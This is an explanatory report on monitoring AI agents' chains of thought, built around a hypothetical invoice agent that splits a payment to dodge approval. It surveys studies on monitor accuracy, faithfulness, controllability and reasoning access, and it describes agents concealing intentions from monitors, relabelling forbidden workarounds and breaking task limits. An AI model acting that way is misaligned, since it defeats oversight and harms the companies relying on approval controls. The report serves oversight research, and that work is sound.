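Puduppully and colleagues ran an experiment that supports the argument but also exposes a gap in it. They trained very small language models on synthetic school maths problems that required up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that required up to 23. The models differed only in the worked steps included with their training problems. The table shows how often each model answered correctly. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

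| Worked steps in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Valid steps, about a fifth of the text scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Steps from an unrelated problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No steps | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The results were as expected from the argument. The model trained on steps from unrelated problems still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so the steps it wrote were irrelevant to its answers on easy problems. On problems with 15 operations, both this model and the one that wrote no steps did badly.

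A model may need text that a person can't follow. The model trained on partly scrambled steps was as accurate as the one trained on valid steps, although none of its written solutions passed the researchers' check. This shows that text can help a model calculate without being a valid explanation. It doesn't show that commercial models drift into gibberish, because Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the text deliberately.

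The best evidence for a current model comes from OpenAI, which had GPT-6 Astra do software work while secretly solving a maths problem that takes Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor with the full record detected the extra work every time. OpenAI told this monitor to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier than looking for misconduct in general.

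The argument stops applying when the model can do the harmful part without writing. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems without any written reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Splitting an invoice is far easier than a 3.6-minute maths problem, so neither model needed to write down a plan to do it.

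A long chain of thought can still omit the harmful decision, because that decision may not be the difficult part of the task. The agent that compares cloud providers may need several pages to work out prices and compliance requirements, but it can decide to favour speed over cost without writing that down. The monitor would then receive a detailed and accurate comparison that leaves out the decision it was meant to detect.

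The argument also doesn't establish where a model writes its intermediate results. An agent can put them in a tool call or a file, so a monitor should receive the agent's actions as well as its chain of thought.

### Tests on maths, physics and planted influences

Puduppully and colleagues found that 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained only on valid steps had invalid reasoning on problems with 23 operations. The share was 0.5% at 15 operations and 7.5% at 20. More than half of the invalid solutions to the hardest problems had correct arithmetic and followed the expected form, but used the wrong quantities from the problem. A monitor would have to compare each step with the original problem to notice this error.

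The tests used maths problems and models with 124 million parameters, and the researchers say the results don't justify direct extrapolation to leading models. The researchers also checked whether the steps were valid, not whether they caused the answer. The 31.6% figure therefore doesn't apply to business agents, but the pattern might. A manufacturer that tests its monitor on routine invoices shouldn't assume that the agent's reasoning will be equally reliable for a disputed invoice in a foreign currency.

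A monitor can also miss a mistake that is visible in the chain of thought. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers identified the first false step in each. Eight models, including one that had written some of the solutions, then acted as monitors. The researchers scored each monitor by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed. The monitors averaged 0.637, where 0.5 is chance, and ranged from 0.525 to 0.844.

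When the researchers also gave the monitors the correct final answer, the average rose to 0.796. Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where a monitor could notice the mismatch without checking the reasoning. There was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. The researchers then took solutions with a wrong answer and told seven of the monitors that the answer was correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the share they flagged when given no answer.

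This study looked at honest mistakes on science questions, not agents at work, and only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the correct answer. But the monitors' reliance on the outcome is worrying for a company that checks payments. The invoice agent's two payments go to the right supplier and add up to the right amount. If the monitor also sees an accounting system message that the invoice is settled in full, it may give less weight to the agent's sentence explaining how it avoided approval.

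Yeadon and colleagues also had the monitors read the solutions one step at a time, without the later steps. This is closer to the position of an inline monitor, which has to assess a payment before the result is available. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 0.614, and the monitors located fewer errors.

*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor can identify the factor behind a model's answer. Each of its 1,514 test cases, spread across 19 tasks, contains a factor that the researchers planted to influence the answer. Monitorability was higher when the model had to reason through the planted factor to reach its answer, as the necessity argument predicts. It was lower in more capable models. When the researchers pressured the models to reveal less, monitorability fell by up to 30% in some tasks that didn't require reasoning through the factor.

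These are constructed tests, not records of business agents at work, so the 30% can't be used to forecast what an invoice agent would do. The difference between tasks probably carries over better, because it has a plausible cause that also applies to agents. It suggests monitors will do better with an agent that has to work out a complicated fraud than with one that simply follows a suggestion in an email.

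### Why chains of thought can become less informative

Training can reduce monitorability if it rewards reasoning for how it looks. Suppose a developer penalises the invoice agent whenever its chain of thought mentions avoiding approval. The agent can escape the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer mentioning it. Davies and Bearman warn that such training puts pressure on models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. After training, the agent might write "settle in two instalments" and still split the payment to avoid approval, which would be harder for a monitor to detect from the chain of thought.

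A model can also become harder to monitor just by becoming more capable. If it can do more between one token and the next, D rises and the model can complete more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Developers have commercial reasons to welcome this, since every token takes time and costs money. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that both technical and commercial pressures could eliminate this way of seeing a model's reasoning.

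A change of architecture can raise D much faster. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A 60-layer model that goes through all its layers four times can perform 240 layers of consecutive computation. It can still write a chain of thought, but it needs one less often. Some research models go further and reason in internal numbers without converting them into words. According to Davies and Bearman, no developer has confirmed using such "latent reasoning" in a leading model.

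### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability with a suite of tasks that includes coding, health questions and actions that need a user's consent. Some of these are much closer to a business agent's work than maths or physics questions are. A second model, acting as the monitor, had to answer a question about Astra's behaviour from the chain of thought, the actions or both. OpenAI scored it with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

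g-mean² = share of positive cases identified × share of negative cases identified

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it identifies no negative cases.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and generally lower when the monitor read everything. It scored higher when the monitor read only actions, though OpenAI considers part of this gain an artefact of the tests.

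OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. When it compared texts of similar length, the gap closed in several tests but remained in the patient-opinion test and in one about destructive actions. A company that lowers an agent's reasoning effort to save money may therefore give its monitor less reasoning to read.

Wording also mattered. In the "Impossible Coding Tasks" test, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate concealment. A monitor for the invoice agent would face the same difficulty if the agent wrote about "instalments" instead of approval limits.

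OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. High controllability is bad for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it for a monitor. OpenAI and other researchers have found that models can sometimes keep behaviour out of their written reasoning. This doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

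The cause of Astra's increased controllability is still uncertain. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning and correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning.

Press reports in September 2026 blamed Astra's architecture. The trade publication Forkast states as fact that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a form of looping, but Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, but a new architecture could still help Astra do more without writing. Forkast also calls the higher controllability an improvement, although it is worse for monitoring.

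Recent models haven't all changed in the same way. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that controllability increased slightly in Claude Mythos 5.1 with the best-performing prompt. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon's controllability was no higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro for texts of similar length. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. The developers use different tests, so these results don't establish which model is easiest to monitor, but they show that greater capability doesn't inevitably cause the decline.

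OpenAI is looking into alternatives that don't rely on written reasoning, including monitoring a model's activations, the numbers that its network produces as it works. A common method is to train a small classifier, known as a probe, on activations from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In principle, a probe could flag the split payment even if the agent wrote nothing about it. But using one requires suitable training examples, access to the model's internals, and evidence that the probe works on cases unlike those examples. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* offers nine tasks for comparing probes with other methods. On these tasks, human reviewers and language models that read the chain of thought often did no better than chance. Activation monitoring may eventually catch some of what these readers miss, but the manufacturer can't yet buy it as a ready-made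 substitute.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent can't determine from a provider's general assurance whether the chain of thought is still informative. Davies and Bearman, whose paper covers developments through October 2026, propose that developers regularly report five things:

- Access and architecture: qualified outsiders receive raw chains of thought and enough detail about the model's architecture to check whether it still needs them.
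- Readability: a calibrated language model rates the text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).
- Faithfulness: the developer runs tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, both before and after the later stages of training.
- Detection: the developer reports the share of harmful behaviour that its monitoring system misses, and how the tested system differs from the one in use.
- Uplift: the developer compares monitors that read actions, reasoning or both.

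The comparison before and after training would be especially useful because it could show whether training had made the reasoning less faithful. The architecture details would help outsiders recognise a model that still writes a chain of thought but no longer depends on it.

Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI against this list. All three fully disclosed uplift but only partly disclosed the other four items. Davies and Bearman consider the full set feasible because at least one developer has reported on each item. That is a little optimistic, since no developer has fully disclosed any item except uplift. Architecture may be the hardest to obtain. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information with outside evaluators if the information were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks.

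Even full disclosure would not preserve monitorability. OpenAI published Astra's poor results, attracted criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge this but argue that disclosure at least lets others notice a decline and respond. They describe two other proposals that would demand more of developers. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report a figure for "opaque serial depth" (roughly the limit D) and have it externally verified. Shah and Dragan want developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

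The most useful disclosure for a deployer would be the monitor's detection rate on tasks like the deployer's own. A general score for detecting coding sabotage is weak evidence of whether a monitor would recognise a split invoice.

### What a clean chain of thought proves

A clean chain of thought is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that a harmful run would have looked different. In the earlier example, a monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 runs a week, two of them harmful. It passes about 948 runs, of which 0.4 on average are harmful. A run that passes therefore has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 500 before the check.

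Now suppose the provider replaces the model and the monitor catches only 20% of harmful runs. On average, 1.6 harmful runs will pass, and the risk after a clean verdict will be about 1 in 600. The verdict looks the same to the manufacturer, but it now provides almost no reassurance.

The catch rate also varies with the kind of harm. If an agent would have to write at length to plan a complicated attack, a full and readable chain of thought that shows no sign of an attack is meaningful evidence that the agent isn't planning one. It is weak evidence that the agent isn't splitting a payment, biasing a recommendation or leaving out a lawsuit, because the agent can decide to do any of these without writing about it.

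An agent can mention the rules in its chain of thought and still break them. The UK AI Security Institute examined a set of Astra's runs in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra considered the limits of its task in every run, but often went on to violate them. An invoice agent could likewise write that payments above €10,000 need approval, then split a larger payment in two to avoid it.

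Suspicious text can also be misleading. OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's coding runs because the model had considered or tried a forbidden shortcut and then undone it. If the invoice agent considers splitting a payment but then asks for approval, it has complied with the policy. A monitor therefore has to compare the reasoning with what the agent does next.

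## Can the deployer or its platform obtain the reasoning?

A monitor needs both an agent's reasoning and its next step to compare them. The manufacturer usually has the payment call, because its own software executes it. But the reasoning is often generated on the provider's computers, and several parties may shorten, encrypt or drop it before it reaches a governance platform.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of access, from deepest to shallowest: the model's internals, such as its activations; the raw chain of thought; the provider's summary of it; and the explanation that a user sees. Each step away from the internals can lose or distort information. A summary, for example, may leave out uncertainty and reversals in the reasoning, or make it look more coherent than it was.

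Suppose the invoice agent writes, "This needs approval, but two smaller payments don't. Is that allowed? The supplier is waiting, so I'll do it." A summary might read, "Planning to settle the invoice in two payments." That is accurate but omits the sentence that reveals the breach. The paper's experiments cover only internals and raw chains of thought, so they don't measure how often summaries omit such details.

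### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

In June 2026, OpenAI did not expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Developers could get a summary only if they requested it, and for the latest models their organisation might first have to verify its identity with OpenAI. The response also reported how many reasoning tokens the model had used. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer would pay for the whole output but be unable to read 86% of it. More recent documentation from Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to models, lists the same summary option next to an example that uses GPT-6 Astra.

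Anthropic's *Thinking* tells developers that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought." Anthropic's interface returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default on most recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, so the monitor has nothing to read unless the developer changes the setting. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer may also fail, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

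Both companies can also send the reasoning as an encrypted block. The agent's software returns the block with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. The manufacturer can store the block but can't read it. Anthropic decrypts it on its own servers, so a provider could in principle recover the reasoning from saved blocks after an incident. A deployer that wanted this would need the provider's agreement.

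Gemini works similarly. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought steps" that always contain an encrypted block and may contain a summary. The summary can be empty because of the developer's settings, because the model did little reasoning, or because the reasoning involved content such as images.

OpenAI and Anthropic give only brief reasons for withholding the raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company exposes reasoning only as summaries "for safety", while Anthropic refers to "preventing misuse". One likely concern is that competitors could train their own models on the text. Withholding it may also help monitoring. If customers could read every word, a provider would have more reason to train the chain of thought to look acceptable, which could make it less informative. But withholding the text mainly helps the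 provider's own monitors, since the manufacturer's monitor never receives it.

Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return summaries. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes the same change for customers who buy Claude through Amazon. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still told customers to contact the sales team if, "in rare cases", they needed the full reasoning from Claude 4 models. Anthropic now says that no display setting returns the full reasoning.

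Buyers should check this in the provider's current documentation, because lists from other sources can be wrong. For example, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compares seven providers and lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning to developers, which contradicts Anthropic and Amazon.

### What a reader gains from a summary

The reasoning summary that a model returns can be empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights with three prompt settings. The models used between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens, more than in their visible answers, yet the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The researchers decided not to evaluate the summaries because even a complete one might not reflect the hidden reasoning.

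METR's catch rates for GPT-5 were 80% with the reasoning and 52% without it. If a summary were as good as the full reasoning but missing half the time, the average catch rate would fall to about 66%. This rough estimate is optimistic, because a summary is probably less informative than the full reasoning.

In a discussion on its developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI confirmed that its older o3 model sometimes left out the reasoning summary, especially when the request included tools. This mattered particularly for agents, whose requests nearly always include tools. OpenAI said it had improved the process for GPT-5.

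Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied how much summaries and full reasoning help a reader predict whether a model's answer is correct. According to Yeadon and colleagues, the benefit varied substantially with how capable the reader was and whether it could also see the prompt. They also caution that, in this kind of test, a reader may predict correctness from the difficulty of the question without checking the reasoning. This variation suggests that the usefulness of a summary relative to the full text is not fixed, so the manufacturer would have to test its own monitor with the prompts and summaries it will receive in use.

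Reasoning summaries may help people less than they expect. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 participants solved ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test. Some saw only a model's answer, some saw its full reasoning before the answer, and others saw a summary of the reasoning next to the answer. Participants with the summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer. They were solving problems rather than looking for misconduct, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding a summary to an approval request will by itself make the head of finance a better reviewer.

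Software can still analyze a model's reasoning from a detailed summary. ReasonDiag, the tool presented in *When the Chain Breaks*, checks individual steps and traces how they depend on one another. It can do this with a summary of dozens of steps, though in less detail than with the raw text.

### From the model's response to the platform

Once the response reaches the agent's software, the deployer or its developer has to record it. Many tools do this with OpenTelemetry's conventions, which divide a run into spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, with a start and an end. Real Python's *LLM observability* explains that spans form a hierarchy, which links all the operations involved in handling a request. The split invoice might produce these spans:

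- Invoice agent's run, 41 seconds
  - Model call, 900 reasoning tokens
  - Tool call: look up invoice
  - Model call, 300 reasoning tokens
  - Tool call: make payment
  - Tool call: make payment

Prompts and outputs are opt-in fields, so a platform that receives only the default fields could show that the agent reasoned for 300 tokens and then called the payment tool twice, but not what the agent wrote. Turning on content recording would help only if the response contained the raw reasoning or a summary of it.

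Tracing software also normally sends a span only after the operation has ended, so a monitor that has to stop a payment needs to receive the proposed call directly from the agent's software or from a gateway.

The conventions are still in development in late 2026, so the names and meanings of fields can change. A platform may have to support several versions of a field at the same time, because customers won't update all their agents at once. If the platform doesn't recognise a new field, the content may be in the trace but missing from the monitor's input.

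### Four kinds of deployment

How much the manufacturer can obtain depends on who runs the model and who runs the software around it.

| Type of agent | Raw chain of thought | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that the deployer runs | Available | Available |
| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model used through the provider's interface | Withheld; summary often available | Available for tools that the deployer runs |
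| Agent inside another company's software | Available only if the software company receives it and passes it on | Depends on the software company |
| A partner's agent | Available only if the partner receives it and shares it | Only calls to the deployer's own systems |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the manufacturer runs such a model on its own computers, its monitor can read the raw reasoning without going through a provider. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight models to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it, but says its own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return raw reasoning through their interfaces, according to *When the Chain Breaks*.

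A deployer that runs the model itself can also monitor its activations. It takes on more of the monitoring work, though, because no provider watches the runs in the background. Ansari (2026) warns in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, while controls outside the model can survive. The manufacturer would therefore still want a check before any call to the payment tool.

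With a closed model, the manufacturer can build the agent's software and read every call the agent makes to the manufacturer's tools, but it can't read the raw reasoning. It can partly compensate by asking the agent to include more information in its ordinary output. For example, the payment tool could require the agent to state the purpose of each payment and the full amount of the invoice. The agent might give a misleading purpose, but the software could check the amount against the accounting system.

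Several recent Claude models can also write a short progress update before a tool call, saying what they have found and what they will do next. Developers can receive these updates without the rest of the reasoning summary. An update such as "Invoice exceeds the approval limit. Sending two smaller payments" would give a monitor a useful warning. However, the model writes updates for the person watching it and can skip them. Anthropic says models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where a monitor would need them most.

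If the manufacturer instead buys an invoice agent as part of its accounting software, the software company receives the model's response, and the manufacturer sees only what that company chooses to show. Salesforce's *Agent Observability* promises insight into an agent's "internal state and reasoning steps" through data such as its choice of tools, the information it retrieved and the version of its prompt. These records could explain many failures, but they aren't a chain of thought. Negotiating harder won't help the manufacturer if the software company uses a closed model and receives only summaries, because the company then has no raw reasoning to pass on.

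Keeping the records on the customer's own computer doesn't change this. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for the reasoning in the local session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a 600-character encrypted signature instead of text.

### Work that passes between companies

Now suppose the supplier also uses an agent, and it sends the manufacturer's agent a message stating a preference for two payments. The manufacturer can record the message but not the reasoning behind it, so it can't tell whether the supplier has a genuine accounting reason, a fraudster has manipulated the supplier's agent, or that agent has learned that smaller payments arrive sooner.

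An investigator can join the companies' records later only if every system along the way passed on the trace's identifier. If the supplier's agent asks a carrier's agent to confirm the delivery but drops the identifier, the manufacturer can't follow the trace past the supplier, even if the carrier kept complete records.

A shared identifier also doesn't give either company the right to read the other's spans. The supplier has good reason to refuse, because its agent's reasoning may contain the lowest price it would accept, its cash position or information about other customers. Sharing encrypted blocks wouldn't help, because the manufacturer can't read them. For some recent Claude models, Anthropic limits the use of these blocks to the account that produced them and any accounts linked to it, so another company's agent generally couldn't continue from them either.

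The companies could make a more modest agreement to attach the invoice number to every message and tool call, keep their records for the same period, and specify which records they would release after a disputed payment. That would allow an investigation, but it wouldn't let the manufacturer's monitor read the supplier's reasoning before the payment. During the run, the manufacturer has to treat the supplier's messages as unverified claims and check them against its own records.

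### The privacy cost of keeping reasoning

Reasoning can contain personal information that appears nowhere else in a trace. An agent that screens job applicants might speculate that a two-year gap in someone's career was due to illness, then give a recommendation that doesn't mention it. A monitor looking for discrimination needs to read that speculation. But if the company stores it, the company then has a record of a guess about an applicant's health, which staff could misuse or an attacker could steal.

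Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training doesn't, and thinks the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. A deployer therefore can't assume it's allowed to keep everything it can collect.

The monitor can reduce the risk by reading the reasoning during the run and saving only its verdict and the sentences that led to an alarm. This protects most employees and customers, but investigators can't reread the reasoning from a run that the monitor wrongly passed. Keeping the full text for a short period, and letting only a few reviewers read it, leaves some time to discover mistakes. Removing names and account numbers before storage also helps, but it can destroy evidence. For example, if the software replaces every invoice number with the same label, nobody can tell whether two payments belong to the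 same invoice.

### What is specific to horizontal platforms

Most of these obstacles have little to do with whether a platform is horizontal. A specialised security product that monitors only payment agents also has no access to the raw reasoning of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and it would face the same problems with a partner's agent or an agent inside someone else's software. Providers impose the restriction on raw reasoning, so governance platforms are not to blame for being unable to read it.

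The provider can read the raw reasoning, but it may not know the manufacturer's rules. It also may not know that two invoice numbers refer to the same delivery, or that the head of finance has approved an exception. The manufacturer has this information but not the reasoning. A provider could in principle apply a customer's policy to the reasoning and return only a verdict, but the customer would have to trust the verdict without being able to check it.

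Because horizontal platforms cover many agents, they receive raw reasoning from some, summaries from others, and only tool calls from the rest. The same alarm threshold won't work equally well for all three, whereas a specialised monitor for a single agent can set its threshold for one kind of input. A horizontal platform's dashboard is also harder to interpret when it shows no suspicious reasoning, because it may include agents whose reasoning the platform never received.

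Covering many departments also increases the privacy risk. A platform that stores the reasoning of the recruitment, payroll and customer service agents in one place is a more attractive target for attackers, and may give compliance staff access to information that only one department should see. The platform can avoid some of this risk by leaving the text in each department's system and collecting only verdicts.

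Horizontal platforms can use the inventory to deal with the uneven inputs. Each agent's entry could state whether the monitor receives raw reasoning, a summary or only actions. It could also state who controls that access and when someone last tested the monitor with that material. If an agent's reasoning field is empty, the platform could mark the agent "reasoning not checked" instead of reporting that it found no problem.

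## Can a monitor act in time, and at what cost?

Even a monitor that receives all of an agent's reasoning may be too late to stop an irreversible step, such as a payment, if the agent keeps working while the monitor reads. The agent can instead wait for the monitor's verdict before each step, but then every invoice takes longer. Either way, the manufacturer has to pay for the computing and find people to review the alerts.

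### The delay from holding steps

Agents already spend much of their time waiting for models and tools to respond. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 calls to public web services that stood in for tools. The median wait was 4.23 seconds for the model and 0.97 seconds for a tool. A step with one call of each kind would take about 5.2 seconds, so a half-second check would lengthen it by about a tenth. Agents in actual use had shorter waits, so the check would add proportionally more time.

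The delay depends on what the check does. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), fixed rules added at most a few milliseconds to each action, while asking a language model for a judgment took 1.2 seconds. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model translates written rules into logical form and a solver checks the agent's actions against them. The translation takes about four seconds, but a company can reuse the result, and the check itself takes 0.27 seconds.

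A check takes longer when it also explains its verdict. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's work. It returns a decision and a reason, plus a question for the user when it refers the decision to a person. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier tested on the same hardware, takes 0.15 seconds but returns just "safe" or "unsafe". Whoever handles the alert then has to work out the reason from the record, so the faster check can take more time overall.

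In *StepGuard* (2026), the check took 0.6 seconds per call and added 2.5 seconds to an average task, about 7% of the total time. These tests suggest that a software check usually takes less time than the step it delays. They used different tasks and computers, so they don't establish which check is fastest.

If the invoice agent takes ten steps and waits 1.57 seconds for a check at each one, the run takes about 16 seconds longer. That delay hardly matters for an invoice due today, but it would matter to a customer waiting on the phone. For a coding agent that takes 300 steps, the same check would add nearly eight minutes.

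A company can avoid most of this delay by holding only consequential steps, such as payments. *Agent-Sentry* similarly uses its model judge for only 3.1% of actions, which cuts the average delay per run from 2.4 to 0.07 seconds.

### The risk of letting the agent continue

Some checks are too slow or expensive to run at every step while the agent waits. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that checks content against a policy, while the main model keeps working. Smaller classifiers select the content for Safety Reasoner to check.

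OpenAI also monitors agents that customers build on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. This gives customers some benefit from reasoning they can't read themselves. But the agent may complete a harmful action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action, so OpenAI still advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

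Whether OpenAI can stop an agent also depends on how the developer has connected it. Through the Responses interface, the monitor can block further work only if the developer uses one of three methods that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Otherwise it can only send alerts, and the developer has to set up a way to receive them. The monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface. A governance platform that records only whether the provider monitors an agent would miss these differences.

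The alerts contain little evidence. They may give a category of concern but not a transcript, and some customers don't get even the category. An alert that reports a successful pause doesn't prove that the agent's software has stopped, so the manufacturer would have to check its own trace to find out whether the second €9,200 had been sent.

For OpenAI's internal work, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A harmful run could therefore continue for an hour, or nearly 700 steps at 5.2 seconds per step.

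An hour's delay may be acceptable for an agent in a sealed test environment, but it is far too long for an instant payment. A deployer can hold each payment until a quick rule has checked it, while a slower monitor reads the agent's reasoning. If the monitor raises an alarm after a payment has gone through, the software can still remove the payment tool before the next one.

### How rare violations create false alarms

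Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 steps a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The company receives about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 10 are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes 84 hours, so the company needs more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only half a real alert a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would save about 42 hours of daily review.

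False alarms also slow the agents down if flagged steps have to wait for a reviewer. If 1% of steps each wait five minutes, the average delay is three seconds per step, about twice as long as *SAFETY SENTRY*'s software check. Steps would wait even longer if alerts arrived faster than the reviewers could handle them.

Now suppose a follow-up check examines each alert before a person does. It keeps 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones:

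real alerts = 9.5 × 0.95 ≈ 9

false alerts = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

About 29 alerts remain, and reviewing them takes about two and a half hours. The company still catches 9 of the 10 harmful steps. Roughly one alert in three now identifies a harmful step, up from one in a hundred.

This calculation assumes that the two checks wrongly flag harmless steps independently of each other. That may be optimistic, because a harmless step that confuses one monitor often confuses another. For example, if a supplier invoices two deliveries separately, both checks may wrongly flag the agent for splitting an invoice.

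If the follow-up check keeps half of the false alerts because of such shared errors, most of the benefit disappears:

| Arrangement | Alerts per day | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,009 | 9.5 | 84 hours |
| Follow-up check with independent errors | 29 | 9 | 2.4 hours |
| Follow-up check that keeps half of the false alerts | 509 | 9 | 42 hours |

A company that tested this follow-up check on all harmless steps could still measure a false-alarm rate of 2%. It would discover the problem only by testing the check on steps that the first monitor has flagged.

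Shared errors on harmful steps matter less here because the follow-up check runs only on steps that the first check flagged. It can't catch a harmful step that the first check missed, even if the two checks' errors are completely independent. If both checks detect the same obvious violations, the follow-up check will discard fewer real alerts.

The best way to avoid shared errors is to give the checks different evidence. For the invoice agent, one check could read the chain of thought and the other could look for separate delivery records in the accounting system. Running the same model twice with slightly different instructions would probably help much less.

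### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a real example of a check that uses little compute followed by one that uses more. They screen for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide harmful information despite its safeguards. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original single-stage system, in which one classifier checked every prompt and another checked every answer. The system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype was very hard to jailbreak but unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

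Part of the cost came from using separate models to reread the same text. Anthropic estimated that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Reusing calculations the main model has already made is much cheaper.

The newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), does this with a probe on the main model's activations. The probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. The system then combines the classifier's score with the probe's. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

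Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The paper's comparison lists 3.5%, but that is a percentage of the computation the older system added. The older system added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, so the figures are consistent. However, the 23.7% and 1% figures come from different Claude models, so they don't compare the two systems on the same traffic.

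The cost of the first stage matters most because that stage has to read everything. In an intermediate version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues used a separate small model for the first stage. It sent only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier but accounted for 77% of the system's cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research finding that a probe backed by a language model can achieve most of the language model's performance for little more than the cost of the probe.

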